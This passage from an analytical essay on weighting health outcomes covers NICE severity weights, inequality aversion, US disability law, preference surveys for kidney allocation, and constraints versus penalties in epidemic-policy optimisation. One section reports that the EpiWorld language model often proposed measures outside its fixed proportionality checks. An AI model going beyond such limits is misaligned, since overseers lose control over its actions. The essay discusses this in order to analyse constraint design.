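### Extra weight for severe illness

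Since 2022, NICE has given extra weight to QALYs from medicines for severe conditions. It measures severity by the future health that patients will lose under current care:

absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the condition − QALYs expected with it

proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the condition

NICE uses whichever shortfall gives the higher weight.

| Weight on each QALY | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
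|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 or more |

In an example from Wailoo, 20-year-old patients would normally live another 60 years in full health. With the condition, they live another 50 years at a quality of 0.5, which is 25 QALYs. They therefore lose 35 QALYs (the absolute shortfall), which is 0.58 of the QALYs they would otherwise have had (the proportional shortfall). NICE discounts future health by 3.5% a year, which reduces the absolute shortfall to about 13 and gives a weight of only 1.2. Without discounting, the shortfall of 35 would be large enough for the top weight.

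Giving extra weight to some patients' health means less health for others. Suppose a drug costs £50,000 more than current care, adds one QALY and has a weight of 1.7. If the health service can produce a QALY elsewhere for £35,000, the same money would have bought 1.43 QALYs for other patients. Funding the drug therefore loses 0.43 QALYs overall, but with the weight it counts as a gain of 0.27. NICE asks committees to look at results with and without the weights, and in its manual it accepts such losses on ethical grounds.

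The sizes of the weights have a less principled origin. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, explain that NICE chose the weights and cut-offs so that the average weight would match the one under an older rule, which favoured treatments that extend life for people close to death. The average has turned out as planned, at 1.125 in 91 decisions made under the new rule, compared with 1.116 when the team applied that rule to 464 earlier decisions. About 65% of the newer decisions got no extra weight.

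Age also affects the two shortfalls differently. In the earlier decisions, the absolute shortfall was above 18 QALYs only for treatments whose patients had an average age below 20. From about age 62, people have fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left to lose, so older patients can qualify only through the proportional shortfall.

It is uncertain whether the public agrees with these cut-offs. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* reports a survey in which people began to favour sicker patients at severity levels well below NICE's cut-offs. The extra value they placed on health gains peaked at a proportional shortfall of around 65%, not at the most extreme shortfalls. Another survey report, *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, which the drug industry's trade association funded, says that NICE has done little to explain its cut-offs. The criticism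 is fair, although drug companies would gain from larger weights. NICE held four workshops on the subject with 23 members of the public in 2025, and has helped commission a much larger study that should report by the end of 2027 (NICE, *Questions from the public*, 2026).

Severity in this sense concerns only the future. Someone who has been ill since childhood gets the same weight as someone who fell ill last month, if they are the same age and have the same prospects. The weights also ignore whether patients belong to a group whose members usually die young.

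### Extra weight for people with less health

A *social welfare function* can take such differences into account. It is a formula that turns the outcomes of many people or groups into one ranking of the alternatives. The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a widely used one for incomes in 1970, and health economists have adapted it:

equivalent health = (mean of h^(1−e))^(1/(1−e))

Here h is the health of each group and e is a number that sets how much inequality matters. The result is the level of health that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. When e is 0, the result is the ordinary average. As e rises, the result moves towards the health of the worst-off group.

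Suppose a country has a poorer half and a richer half, and two plans for its health budget. Under the first plan, the poorer half can expect 62 years of healthy life and the richer half 76. Under the second, they can expect 63 and 74. The first plan is more unequal but has the higher total, 138 against 137. With e at 10, the calculation raises each of a plan's two figures to the power of −9, averages the results, and raises that average to the power of −1/9.

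| e | Equivalent health, 62 and 76 | Equivalent health, 63 and 74 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| 1 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| 3 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| 10 | 65.9 | 66.5 |

The ranking switches when e is about 3.8, so someone has to decide whether e should be above or below that.

Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, tried to estimate e by surveying the public. They told people that the poorest fifth of the population could expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74, then asked them to choose between two programmes. Programme A always gave the richest fifth seven more years and the poorest three. Programme B gave the richest three more years and the poorest eight, and the team gradually reduced the eight over seven questions. They inferred each person's value of e from the point at which that person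 stopped choosing B.

The median value of e was 10.95. Under the formula, this corresponds to switching when Programme B offers the poorest fifth about 3.5 years. The median respondent would therefore give up four years for the richest fifth to gain an extra half-year for the poorest. For small changes, the weight on the poorest fifth relative to the richest is (74 ÷ 62)^e, or about 7.

Adjusting for inequality can change real decisions. Robson and colleagues applied their result, an e of 10.95, to an earlier study of two ways to spend the same budget on reminders for bowel cancer screening. Sending reminders to everyone would gain 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people, and concentrating them in poorer areas would gain 3,850. After the adjustment, the figures became 3,260 and 3,310. The targeted reminders have the higher adjusted figure whenever e is above about 8.

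The median estimate of e, 10.95, is less precise than it looks. Its confidence interval runs from 10.95 to 10.95 because the answers could produce only a few values of e, and resampling never changed the median. The survey had 244 usable respondents. Only 3% of the weighted responses favoured maximising total health, which gives little support to the claim that the public prefers a plain sum, and 16% favoured the rich. Another 27% put so much value on narrowing the gap between rich and poor that they would accept smaller gains for the poor to achieve it. No value of e can represent this view, because the formula never counts a loss of health as an improvement.

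Other surveys have produced very different estimates. Robson and colleagues cite an earlier English estimate of 28.9, which would raise the weight on the poorest fifth from about 7 to about 166. They suggest that people may give more egalitarian answers face to face, and that their own survey, which included a video explaining the arguments, may have made extreme answers less common. In two Spanish studies, the typical respondent chose the egalitarian programme every time, so the researchers couldn't calculate a value. Several respondents to NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) opposed fixed weights because the published estimates still differed so widely.

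### NICE's position on inequality

NICE has decided not to set a value for e. Under rules it introduced in May 2025, a drug company may submit an analysis of how a treatment's benefits and costs are distributed across social groups, usually fifths of the population ranked by deprivation. If robust evidence shows that the treatment would substantially reduce health inequality, the committee may accept a higher cost per QALY than it otherwise would. It can also require a lower cost per QALY for a treatment that would increase inequality.

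Some respondents to the consultation wanted NICE to use the Atkinson formula with temporary weights until better research was available. NICE replied that a fixed weight would be too simple, because the right allowance for inequality depends on which groups are involved, what caused the inequality and how certain the evidence is. It also doubted that further surveys would produce an agreed set of weights.

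Committees have hardly used the new rules. As of July 2026, NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) found only two published cases in which a company had submitted such figures since the change. In one, the committee accepted that the cancer drug pembrolizumab could reduce inequality in cervical cancer and said this could affect the acceptable cost. In the other, the committee decided that zanidatamab, for biliary tract cancer, would make a negligible difference. NICE says it expected few cases, because the rules are for exceptional circumstances and the analyses take time and money.

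The choice of e could matter less than an uncertain assumption about who loses out when the health service pays for a new drug. That spending leaves less money for other care, and NICE's *Support document* tells analysts to start by assuming that the resulting loss of health falls equally on all social groups. Some research suggests that it falls more heavily on deprived groups, though other researchers dispute this. If deprived groups do lose more, an expensive drug that mostly helps poorer patients could still leave poorer people worse off overall.

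### What American law forbids

American law addresses the disability problem by restricting how measures of health benefit can be used. Since 2010, the Affordable Care Act has barred Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. In 2024, the federal health department added a broader rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The rule bars these programmes from denying people treatment, or giving them unequal access to it, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability.

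Texas and several other states sued over another part of the same package of rules, the requirement to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting possible, and the Justice Department declined to defend it, according to NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026). A judge struck out that requirement on 23 September 2026, according to a statement by the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD (2026)). The *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) lists the provisions to be removed, and the rule on valuing life extension is not among them, so the case left that rule in place. However, the states had originally asked the court to strike out the whole package, and the settlement allows them to revive the claims that the court dismissed.

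In the example of the fatal infection, the rule would stop the hospital from using the 0.5 weight to favour the patient in full health. The hospital could comply by counting every added year of life equally, so that both patients gain ten years, and then choosing between them by lottery. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American group that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, publishes a similar measure alongside QALYs.

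Counting added years equally, whatever their quality, also has a drawback. Suppose two drugs each give the same patients ten more years, but one leaves them in constant pain and the other doesn't. Both drugs would score the same, although the patients would certainly prefer the second. The federal rule is narrower than a ban on QALYs and allows a preference for the second drug, since choosing it doesn't disadvantage anyone for being disabled.

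### What a formula for outcomes leaves out

Severity weights and the Atkinson formula both make a sum more sensitive to who gains, but they still rank policies only by the health that people end up with. Two policies with the same outcomes get the same score, however they were carried out. A government might reach 63 and 74 years by opening clinics that people choose to attend, or by detaining patients until they finish their treatment. For any value of e, the formula gives both policies the same equivalent health, so the detentions don't affect the score.

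If the two groups are the same size, the Atkinson formula also gives the same score when they swap places. This is a reasonable way to be impartial, but it ignores how an inequality arose. If one group is less healthy because hospitals turned its members away for decades, many people would say that the health service owes it more than a group that is equally unhealthy for other reasons. NICE's reply to the consultation similarly listed the causes of an inequality among the things that committees should weigh.

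A designer could add a penalty for each detention, but enough extra health could still justify detaining someone. People who think of freedom as a right usually mean that the government may not detain a patient merely because doing so raises the total. A constraint expresses this better than a penalty does. The American rule on disability works as a constraint, because a hospital can't justify breaking it by showing that it saved more QALYs.

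### Who should decide

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about these questions. Some would let many small benefits outweigh a life and others never would, and they differ on how much priority the worst-off should get. Daniels and Sabin think no principle precise enough to settle such disputes commands general agreement, so a health service needs a fair way of deciding that people can accept even when they lose. They call their proposal *accountability for reasonableness*, and it has four conditions:

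- Publicity. The decision and the reasons for it must be open to everyone affected.
- Relevance. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs within a limited budget.
- Revision and appeals. People must be able to challenge a decision, and the service must be able to change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Enforcement. Someone must make sure that the service meets the other three conditions.

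NICE meets much of this. Its manual requires committees to explain their reasoning and respond to comments, and allows organisations that took part in an appraisal to appeal. This is far better than the UK liver score, whose existence one patient discovered by accident. But discounts on drug prices are often confidential. Outside organisations can get a company's economic model only on request, and may run it only to test its reliability. Wailoo and colleagues could study the severity weights only because they had access to confidential data.

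The relevance condition is harder to judge. In April 2026, NICE raised the normal limit for new treatments from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. NICE's *Rationale for implementation approach* says that ministers directed it to do so, and that this was not a typical change of method. The government had agreed to raise the limit as part of a trade deal on medicines with the United States. Patients could accept access to new drugs as a reason, but avoiding tariffs has little to do with meeting health needs, even if it matters to the country.

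Elected ministers have a better claim than health economists to decide how much public money a year of life is worth. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* calls this threshold a matter of public policy, but keeps the ban on ministers dictating NICE's guidance on particular treatments. This division of labour seems sensible, though ministers can still set the threshold for a poor reason.

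Another weakness of a fair procedure is that it gives no guidance on how to vote. A committee can publish its reasons, hear appeals and still choose badly. Oregon held 47 public meetings before its commission drew up a ranking, but few of the people who attended were on Medicaid.

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who has defended social welfare functions in several books, answers the disagreement differently. He starts from individual claims rather than a total. Each person has a claim in favour of the policy under which they would be better off, and the claim is stronger if they have more to gain or are worse off to begin with. A formula that gives extra weight to the worse-off is a way to balance these claims. Adler would also apply it to people's whole lives and to their well-being in general, including income. This is a criticism of most uses of the Atkinson formula in health, because a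 formula that counts only health treats a rich person and a poor person with the same healthy life expectancy as equally well off.

On this view, an explicit formula can work alongside a parliament or a committee. Elected representatives can choose the value of e and set rights as constraints that the formula must respect. Defenders of such formulas can add that a committee which refuses to choose a weight will use one anyway. If it approves a drug at £45,000 per QALY because the patients are poor, and would otherwise have stopped at £35,000, it has given their QALYs a weight of about 1.3. NICE denies that its flexibility amounts to a fixed weight, and it's right that the weight could reasonably vary with the evidence and the causes of the inequality. But if another committee's decision implied a weight of 3 in a very similar case, patients turned down by the first committee would deserve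 an explanation, and they would know to ask for one only if somebody had worked out both weights.

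## Setting weights and limits: surveys, trade-off curves and fixed rules

A committee can set a weight by asking people what it should be. The surveys of inequality aversion used this approach to estimate a single number, e. An organ-allocation formula balances urgency, survival, travel and other factors, so its designers need a method that produces several weights at once.

### Comparing goals two at a time

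While designing its points systems, the US transplant network invited patients, donor families, clinicians and the general public to compare the goals of organ allocation two at a time. For each pair, participants said which goal mattered more and by how much. A standard procedure called the analytic hierarchy process then turned their answers into weights.

Suppose a participant says that urgency matters twice as much as survival after the transplant, that survival matters twice as much as efficient travel, and that urgency matters eight times as much as travel. These answers don't quite fit together, because two times two is four. The procedure deals with this by averaging. For each goal, it multiplies the ratios that compare the goal with itself and with the other two, then takes the cube root:

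urgency: (1 × 2 × 8)^(1/3) = 2.52

survival: (1/2 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 1.00

travel: (1/8 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.40

Scaled to add up to 100, these become 64 points for urgency, 26 for survival and 10 for travel.

The network's committees treated the results as advice, looked at simulations of who would receive organs under different weights, and then set the points themselves. That seems wise, because it is hard to judge how important a goal is without knowing how much the candidates differ on it. For example, it may be right to choose between two candidates by travel time if their chances of survival differ by one percentage point and one of them is six hours further away, even though almost everyone would agree that survival matters more than travel.

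Consulting people once didn't settle the weights for good either, as the board's later change to the lung formula showed.

### Choosing between patients

People may find it easier to choose between two patients than between two abstract goals. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used such choices to set weights for kidney exchanges, which help patients whose willing donor has the wrong blood or tissue type. If Ann's donor matches Bob and Bob's donor matches Ann, the two pairs can swap. Longer loops are also possible, and a program searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Often several sets tie, so the program needs a tie-breaking rule.

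The team first asked 100 people to name four facts about patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The team kept the three that people most often said a policy should consider. Age came first, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, although the instructions had used age as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking came next (53 for, 5 against), followed by general health (44 for, 9 against).

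Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. These traits made eight profiles, and everyone judged all 28 possible pairs.

To turn the choices into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating chess players and sports teams. It gives each profile a score p such that

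chance that people choose i over j = p_i ÷ (p_i + p_j)

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
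| 70 | Five a day | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The model predicts that people will choose the first profile over the second 1 ÷ 1.236 = 81% of the time.

These scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly. If 99% of people would give a kidney to someone who stands to gain 11 years over someone who stands to gain ten, the first patient's score will be 99 times the second's, even though the first gains only one more year. Using the scores as ordinary weights in an objective would therefore be a mistake. It would make one transplant for the top profile (1.000) worth more than four transplants for people who differ only in having had skin cancer (4 × 0.236 = 0.944), and nobody in the survey said anything like that.

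Freedman and colleagues avoided this problem with a constraint. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks the set of swaps with the highest total score from those that reach this number. A patient's profile can therefore affect who gets a kidney but can never reduce the number of kidneys transplanted.

They tested the program in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Without the scores, every profile had about the same chance, but with them, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change was among patient-donor pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

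The team also replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993 that kept the profiles in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. This is reassuring, since the survey gives much better evidence about the order of the profiles than about the gaps between their scores. The matches stayed stable because the scores only break ties. A formula that traded the scores off against the number of transplants would be far more sensitive to their exact values.

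Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants were online workers with no special knowledge of transplants, and the team wants patients, donors and surgeons involved. Some popular views perhaps shouldn't count, either. For example, the participants penalised patients more for heavy drinking than for a history of cancer, but a transplant service might decide that past drinking shouldn't affect anyone's priority unless it affects how well the transplant works.

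### Would people give the same answer next week?

Most surveys of this kind ask each question once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people the same kidney-allocation dilemmas in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout to make repeats harder to spot. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, almost everyone answered three easy dilemmas consistently. On three that divided the group, people gave an answer other than their usual one 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six dilemmas.

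People took longer over the answers that broke their usual pattern, averaging 13.7 seconds in one dilemma compared with 9.1 for the others, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason. They changed their minds most when the two patients came out nearly equal by their own estimated weights. Unfortunately, these close calls are also the most informative. Someone who prefers a patient with 20 years to gain over a similar patient with five reveals only that they care about years of life, and finding out how much they care requires a choice they find hard.

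The instability also affected the models. When Boerstler and colleagues trained two models on different sessions of the same person's answers, the models agreed about 80% of the time. Models of two different people agreed 73% of the time, which is not much less. But some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. When the team replaced the participants with an artificial one that followed fixed rules perfectly, the models still agreed only 89% of the time.

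A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same instability. The 404 people analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the dilemma. Some seemed to simplify their approach and rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, while others varied with no clear pattern.

Keswani and colleagues ask which answer a system should follow when someone answers the same question in two different ways. That depends on why the answer changed. The later answer is the better guide if the participant has thought it over and decided that drinking shouldn't count, but the earlier one is better if they are tired of dilemmas and have started looking only at age. A record of choices doesn't show which of these happened, so a survey would also have to ask people for their reasons.

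The random changes matter less for weights based on a whole population, where many of them cancel out, than for a tool that is supposed to imitate one doctor or committee member.

Averaging doesn't help if the formula can't represent how people decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans while they worked through kidney-allocation dilemmas. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. Some, who had been told that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. A weighted sum treats the gap between one year and four the same as the gap between four and seven, but for these people only the second could affect the decision. Others ignored small differences, or cared whether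 a patient had any children but not how many.

People in the interviews also explained the same choice in different ways. Some gave lower priority to heavy drinkers because they expected them to neglect the new kidney, and others because they held them responsible for their illness. Both groups might put the same weight on drinking. But if a study then showed that former drinkers look after their kidneys as well as anyone, the first group would want to remove the weight and the second would want to keep it.

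Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion during the conversation, and six said they were unsure of their judgements. Seventeen wanted AI used only cautiously in this area, with substantial human oversight. Twenty interviews can't establish how common any of this is in the population, but they show that a model can predict a person's choices fairly well and still misrepresent what that person cares about.

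Surveys therefore seem better at finding out which considerations people accept, and roughly in what order, than at producing exact weights. (Developers also use people's choices to train reward functions directly, which raises further problems.)

### Leaving the weights open

Before choosing weights, designers can also work out what each choice would lead to. Suppose a city is comparing five epidemic plans by their effects on hospital admissions and days of school closure.

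| Plan | Days of closure | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 10 | 600 |
| C | 25 | 500 |
| D | 40 | 200 |
| E | 50 | 300 |

Plan D has fewer days of closure and fewer admissions than Plan E, so nobody who cares only about these two things should choose E. The other four plans form the *Pareto front*, the set of options where switching to another can reduce closures or admissions only by increasing the other. The city can discard E without deciding how bad a day of closure is, but it has to decide that before choosing among A, B, C and D.

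One way to find the front is to try many weights. If the city adds up admissions plus w for each day of closure and picks the option with the lowest total, it will choose A when w is above 40, B when w is between 13.3 and 40, and D when w is below 13.3. In *Balancing Competing Objectives for Welfare-Aware Machine Learning with Imperfect Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues trace a front this way for YouTube videos, trading off how many people watch against how trustworthy the videos are. Giving up the first 0.1% of maximum viewing raised average quality by 1.0%. Much further along the curve, a similar gain in quality required giving up 6.5% of viewing. The city's returns also diminish, from 40 admissions prevented per extra day of closure when going from A to B to only 13 when going from B to D.

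No value of w selects Plan C, although it is on the front. At w = 13.3, for example, B and D both total about 733, while C totals 833. Rolf and colleagues prove that weights can reach every point on the front, but their proof allows the decision-maker to choose between policies at random. Tossing a coin between B and D would give 25 days of closure and 400 admissions on average, which is better than C. A video site can mix policies this way across thousands of videos, but a city has only one epidemic and will end up with either 600 admissions or 200. If its hospitals can cope with 500 admissions and its parents won't accept 40 days of closure, C may be the best plan, but the city won't find it by varying the weight alone.

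*Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) varies the weight to produce a range of COVID-19 policies, from lenient to strict. It trains one policy for each weight, from about 0.01 to about 40, and keeps that weight the same for all cities and dates. In the simulations, simple rules based on case counts came close to some of the learned policies, so the main benefit was the wider choice of trade-offs.

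*Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) searches for the Pareto front without choosing weights. It uses a model of the first Belgian wave that had informed the government's decisions about leaving lockdown. The model divides the population into ten age groups and tracks their contacts at home, work, school and elsewhere. Each week, the policy sets the share of normal contacts to allow, separately for work, school and leisure.

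The reward in this system is a pair of scores. One counts new infections or, in a second version, new hospital admissions. The other counts the contacts that people miss because of the restrictions, as a proxy for the burden on society. A single trained neural network covers the whole trade-off curve between the two. An official enters target numbers of admissions and missed contacts and the number of weeks they cover, and the network proposes restrictions to match. After each week, the system subtracts that week's admissions and missed contacts from the targets before proposing the next restrictions.

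Reymond and colleagues report that the network learned to ease the social burden whenever hospital admissions were low enough. This behaviour is sensible but a modest test of the method. The more important result is that the method works in a realistic epidemic model with continuous choices, because officials could use the trade-off curve to see what they would be giving up.

A trade-off curve shows officials only what its designers chose to measure. The burden score adds up missed contacts across the population, so a child's missed hour with a teacher counts the same as an adult's missed hour in a bar. Two policies with equal totals look equally burdensome even if one falls almost entirely on teenagers. The designers could add a separate score for each age group, but Reymond and colleagues note that the number of optimal policies can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. An official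 can take in a curve with two axes, but with six, somebody has to narrow down the options first, using weights of some kind.

Trying other weights is a useful check, even for a team that has fixed its own. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that researchers should vary the weights as part of their main analysis. If a small change leads to a very different policy, Zhao says, the study has found a problem with its objective rather than a winning policy. The phone clinic would fail this check, since halving the weight on vaccinations sent the call to a different household.

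### Reading weights off past decisions

Some researchers work out what governments already seem to have valued, instead of using surveys or choosing weights openly. In a 2021 pandemic study, Trott and colleagues used the AI Economist, a framework for training economic policies in simulation. Simulated state governors set restrictions, a simulated federal government paid subsidies, and the objective combined a health score with an economic score. The team inferred how much weight each state gave to health from the restrictions it had actually imposed. Policies trained on this objective scored better than the real ones.

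The five plans show how such an inference works. If the city chose Plan B to minimise admissions plus w for each day of closure, then w must have been between 13.3 and 40. An analyst could then train a system with a w of, say, 25.

But the city chose Plan B before it knew what would happen. Suppose its advisers had thought that long closures barely work, and expected 500 admissions under D instead of 200. Choosing B over D would then show only that w was above 3.3, and an analyst who uses the true figures will greatly overestimate how much the city cared about keeping schools open. The city may also have rejected D because it lacked the legal power to close schools for 40 days, or because an election was coming. If it had chosen C, no value of w could explain the choice, so any weight the analyst reported would be wrong.

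Inferred weights have an advantage over surveys because governments answer for their decisions, while survey participants lose nothing by answering carelessly. They are also useful for criticising a government by its own standards. If a different policy would have saved more lives at a lower economic cost, the government should want to know, whatever its priorities were. Such criticism is probably the best use of a result like that of Trott and colleagues.

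Past choices are much weaker as a guide to what should count. Like the care-management algorithm, a weight inferred from lockdown decisions could carry forward the neglect of any group that governments overlooked in 2020. The method also cannot show that a government cared too little about health, because it takes that government's priorities as correct.

### How a penalty gets outbid

Some rules, such as a ban on detaining patients, don't belong on a trade-off curve at all.

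Suppose a health agency tries to enforce this ban by subtracting 50 QALYs for each person detained. The table shows three outbreaks in which detaining one carrier would protect other people.

| Health gained by detaining one person | Score with a penalty of 50 | Score with a penalty of 1,000 | With a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 QALYs | −30 | −980 | Not available |
| 80 QALYs | +30 | −920 | Not available |
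| 1,200 QALYs | +1,150 | +200 | Not available |

The first penalty is too small to rule out detention in the second outbreak. The larger one is enough for that outbreak, but the gain from detention outweighs it in the third. A constraint removes detention from the list of options before the optimiser compares scores, so detention is ruled out however large the gain.

Zhao makes this argument for medicine, saying that designers shouldn't represent a hard clinical exclusion only as a large negative reward, because optimisation can override it when the expected gain is large enough. The paper is a review and doesn't test this experimentally, but the arithmetic is enough to show it. The penalty of 1,000 also fails if a faulty forecast puts the gain from detaining someone at 1,200 QALYs when the true figure is 12.

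A penalty larger than any possible gain would work like a constraint, but agencies rarely know the largest possible gain. Even when they do, a constraint is simpler to write.

The wording of a constraint also affects what it permits. Many learning systems limit *expected* harm, which is the average across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose an agency allows at most one expected death a year from side effects. A vaccine with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 900 people in a given year would meet that limit, because its expected toll is 0.9 deaths. Zhao warns that limits on averages may not be enough when violations are rare but severe, and suggests checking individual actions and giving clinicians the authority to intervene.

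If every available option breaks a rule, a system that treats the rule as a constraint has nothing to choose, while one that penalises violations can still choose the option that breaks the rule least. A hospital with nine ventilators can't obey a rule that all ten patients who need one must get one. Absolute rules therefore work best when they forbid an action, because the system can usually comply by doing nothing.

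There is also a moral objection to constraints, since many people who oppose detaining a patient to gain 20 QALYs would accept it to stop a plague that might kill a million. A very large penalty describes their view better than a constraint does. A reasonable compromise is to keep the constraint in the software and let an elected official lift it in an emergency, so that someone has to defend the decision in public.

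### Fixed checks in EpiWorld

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for epidemic policy that combines fixed rules with optimisation. A language model proposes restrictions for American states, and a learned simulator forecasts hospital admissions under each proposal.

Before the language model makes a proposal, fixed checks determine which actions are permissible. One enforces the official order of priority for vaccines and forbids allocating them by price or insurance. Another tests whether restrictions are proportionate. It allows stricter measures only at certain stages of an epidemic, requires legal authority for a lockdown, and sets a minimum of 14 days for stepping measures down once the epidemic is shrinking. The system adjusts its estimates using results from its simulated epidemics, but it can't use those results to loosen the checks.

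Memon and colleagues compared the system's choices with historical policy over eight weeks. Hospital admissions fell by 59.3% in a test based on American data from the Omicron wave (37.5% with the best competing method), by 22.0% in a simulated COVID-19 epidemic (13.9%) and by 33.0% in simulated influenza (20.9%).

All of these figures come from simulation, including the first, for the Omicron wave. The optimiser might have exploited errors in the learned simulator, so the team also tested the COVID-19 policies in the separate simulator that had generated the training data. The reduction there was slightly larger, at 25.5%. This is a good check, but the team couldn't run it for the American data, which produced the headline figure of 59.3%.

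The general formulation allows for other goals, such as budgets and equity, but the main comparison counts only hospital admissions, so the results provide little information about the burden of restrictions. Counting only admissions also put at least one competing method at a disadvantage, because its training objective penalised strictness and the comparison gave it no credit for leniency.

The closest thing to a measure of burden is a comparison in an appendix, where the team replaced the language model with a simple rule that tightens restrictions as the epidemic gets worse. The average strictness was almost the same (0.485 for the rule and about 0.50 for the full system, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the rule cut admissions by 21.4% and the full system by 39.3%. The language model therefore seems to do better through timing and targeting, at least in that simulated epidemic. Because the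 comparison is with another program, it doesn't show whether the system was stricter than the states actually were, and an average can't show whether a few places bore most of the restrictions. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that political and economic constraints are outside the system's present goals.

Because the objective scores only admissions, it does not penalise strictness, so the proportionality check is the only protection for people's freedom. How well it does this is debatable. Across 2,640 decisions based on the American data, the checks allowed at most hand hygiene in 42% of cases, mild measures in 21%, and some kind of closure in 37%. They never allowed a full stay-at-home order. But only 59% of the language model's proposals were within the limits.

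Most of the rest, 39% of all proposals, kept masks and testing in place as a wave declined, even though the checks had already called for fewer measures. Memon and colleagues regard these as nearly harmless. They class the remaining 2% as unsafe and send them to a human for approval.

A list of permitted actions does not strictly constrain a language model, because the model can still propose something else. For the constraint to hold, separate software has to block the proposal, or a person has to refuse it. The kidney-exchange program, by contrast, can't return a solution with fewer transplants than the maximum, because the solver rejects it.

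### Do constraints only move the problem?

Someone still has to write the constraints, and can get them wrong in the same ways as an objective. *Proportionate*, for example, is no easier to define than *good*. In EpiWorld, the language model kept masks and testing in place as a wave declined, which the proportionality check forbade. Memon and colleagues think the language model was right. If they are right, the check was misspecified for more than a third of the decisions.

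Cohen, Nissanholtz-Gannot and Adler (2026), in *The AI inversion model*, show how far the problem can move. They propose blocking unethical recommendations by a medical AI without having to define what a good one is. Their software compares the wording of each recommendation with two reference points, one representing justified care and the other callous indifference to patients, both derived from court rulings and the literature on medical ethics. It then calculates

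P = similarity to indifference ÷ (similarity to justified care + similarity to indifference)

and blocks anything with a P above 0.55. Cohen and colleagues admit that this threshold is a placeholder with no data behind it, and would leave hospital ethics committees to set the real one. So the committee has to choose a number after all, and it is a harder number to think about than most weights, since few people have a view on how similar a sentence may be to indifference. In one of their examples, the software stops an operation because nobody has verified the patient's consent. A rule that looks for a signed form would do the same with no score at all.

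The signed form suggests that constraints are most useful when people can agree on a limit without agreeing on how to weigh competing goals, and when an outsider can check whether a decision crossed it. "No vaccine goes to the highest bidder" meets both conditions. People who disagree about how to rank nurses, teachers and pensioners can support it, and an inspector can check it against the delivery records. "Restrictions must be proportionate" meets neither until someone specifies which measures are allowed at which stage, and doing so revives the original disagreements.

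A constraint also does not improve the choices it permits. The nurses' programme cut remote visits to whatever minimum its contract set. Whoever sets a limit should therefore expect the system to operate at that limit, and choose a level they would accept every week. A minimum set on the assumption that managers would normally do much better is too low once an optimiser replaces them.

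## Learning and repairing objectives from feedback

Weights and limits set in advance cover only the concerns that someone thought of. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to correct an objective after it is written, using past decisions, people's comparisons of outcomes or plain-language instructions. Most of the evidence on health tasks comes from simulators, including the simulated town whose objective left out political cost.

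### Staying close to past practice

Without collecting any new judgements, an agency can train a new policy on the proxy but subtract points when the new policy strays from a reference policy, such as the agency's own past practice. Laidlaw and colleagues worked out what this method can guarantee.

The guarantee depends on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that the reference policy encounters, which must be above 0. It also depends on how differently the two policies spend their time. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of time it spends in each situation, taking each action. The gap between two policies is

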